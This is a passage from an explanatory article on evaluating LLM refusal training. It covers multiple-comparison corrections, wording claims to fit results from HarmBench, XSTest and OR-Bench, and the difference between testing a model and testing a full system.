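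Corrections also require more data, because they make the significance threshold stricter. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the necessary sample size by 2.11. The same calculation for five benchmarks gives about 1.5. A developer who wants to claim an improvement on every benchmark does not need a correction. That claim requires a significant result on each one, so a single false positive is not enough to support it, and each test can keep the 5% level.

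### Wording the claim

The developer could describe the results in three ways:

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "After training, the model gave harmful responses to 12% of 300 HarmBench prompts, down from 20%." | One benchmark, an accurate judge and a paired interval |
| "Training reduced this model's harmful compliance on two benchmarks with different authors and judges. Over-refusal fell on XSTest and rose on OR-Bench." | Benchmarks chosen in advance, with every result reported |
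| "The method makes language models refuse harmful requests more reliably without refusing more harmless ones." | Several models and training runs, several benchmarks of each kind, and no rise in over-refusal above a limit set in advance |

The results support the HarmBench wording if the developer has checked the classifier against human labels. They also support the wording that reports a fall on XSTest and a rise on OR-Bench. They do not support the general wording, because the developer trained only one model, once, and over-refusal exceeded the limit on OR-Bench. Testing on five more sets of harmful requests would not justify the general wording, because the missing evidence concerns other models, other training runs and harmless prompts.

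The claim should also state whether the developer tested a model alone or a complete system, meaning a model with its surrounding software. Hardy and colleagues found that agent benchmarks ranked complete systems very reliably (0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect) but the underlying models less reliably (0.15 to 0.84). Similarly, a refusal test of a chatbot with a content filter supports a claim about the chatbot, but only a much weaker claim about the model inside it.

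Results from one benchmark are enough to support a claim worded to cover only HarmBench. A general claim can be rejected on the basis of a single bad result. The OR-Bench result alone is good evidence against the claim that this trained model does not refuse more harmless requests, regardless of the results on the other benchmarks.

A single benchmark may also be the best guide when it closely matches the intended use. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares ways of choosing a training method for image and text classifiers that rely on misleading cues. On one test dataset, choosing by the most similar benchmark worked better than choosing by the average of the valid benchmarks, which in turn worked better than choosing by the average of all of them. Likewise, a pharmacy that wants a chatbot to answer questions about medicines would learn more from a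 good set of harmless drug questions than from an average over XSTest and OR-Bench.

Oh points out that researchers can match their wording to the evidence without running new experiments. For the invented method, the abstract could read: "Training reduced harmful compliance by 8 points on HarmBench and 6 points on StrongREJECT in one model. Over-refusal fell by 4 points on XSTest but rose by 6 points on OR-Bench, mainly on questions about drugs."
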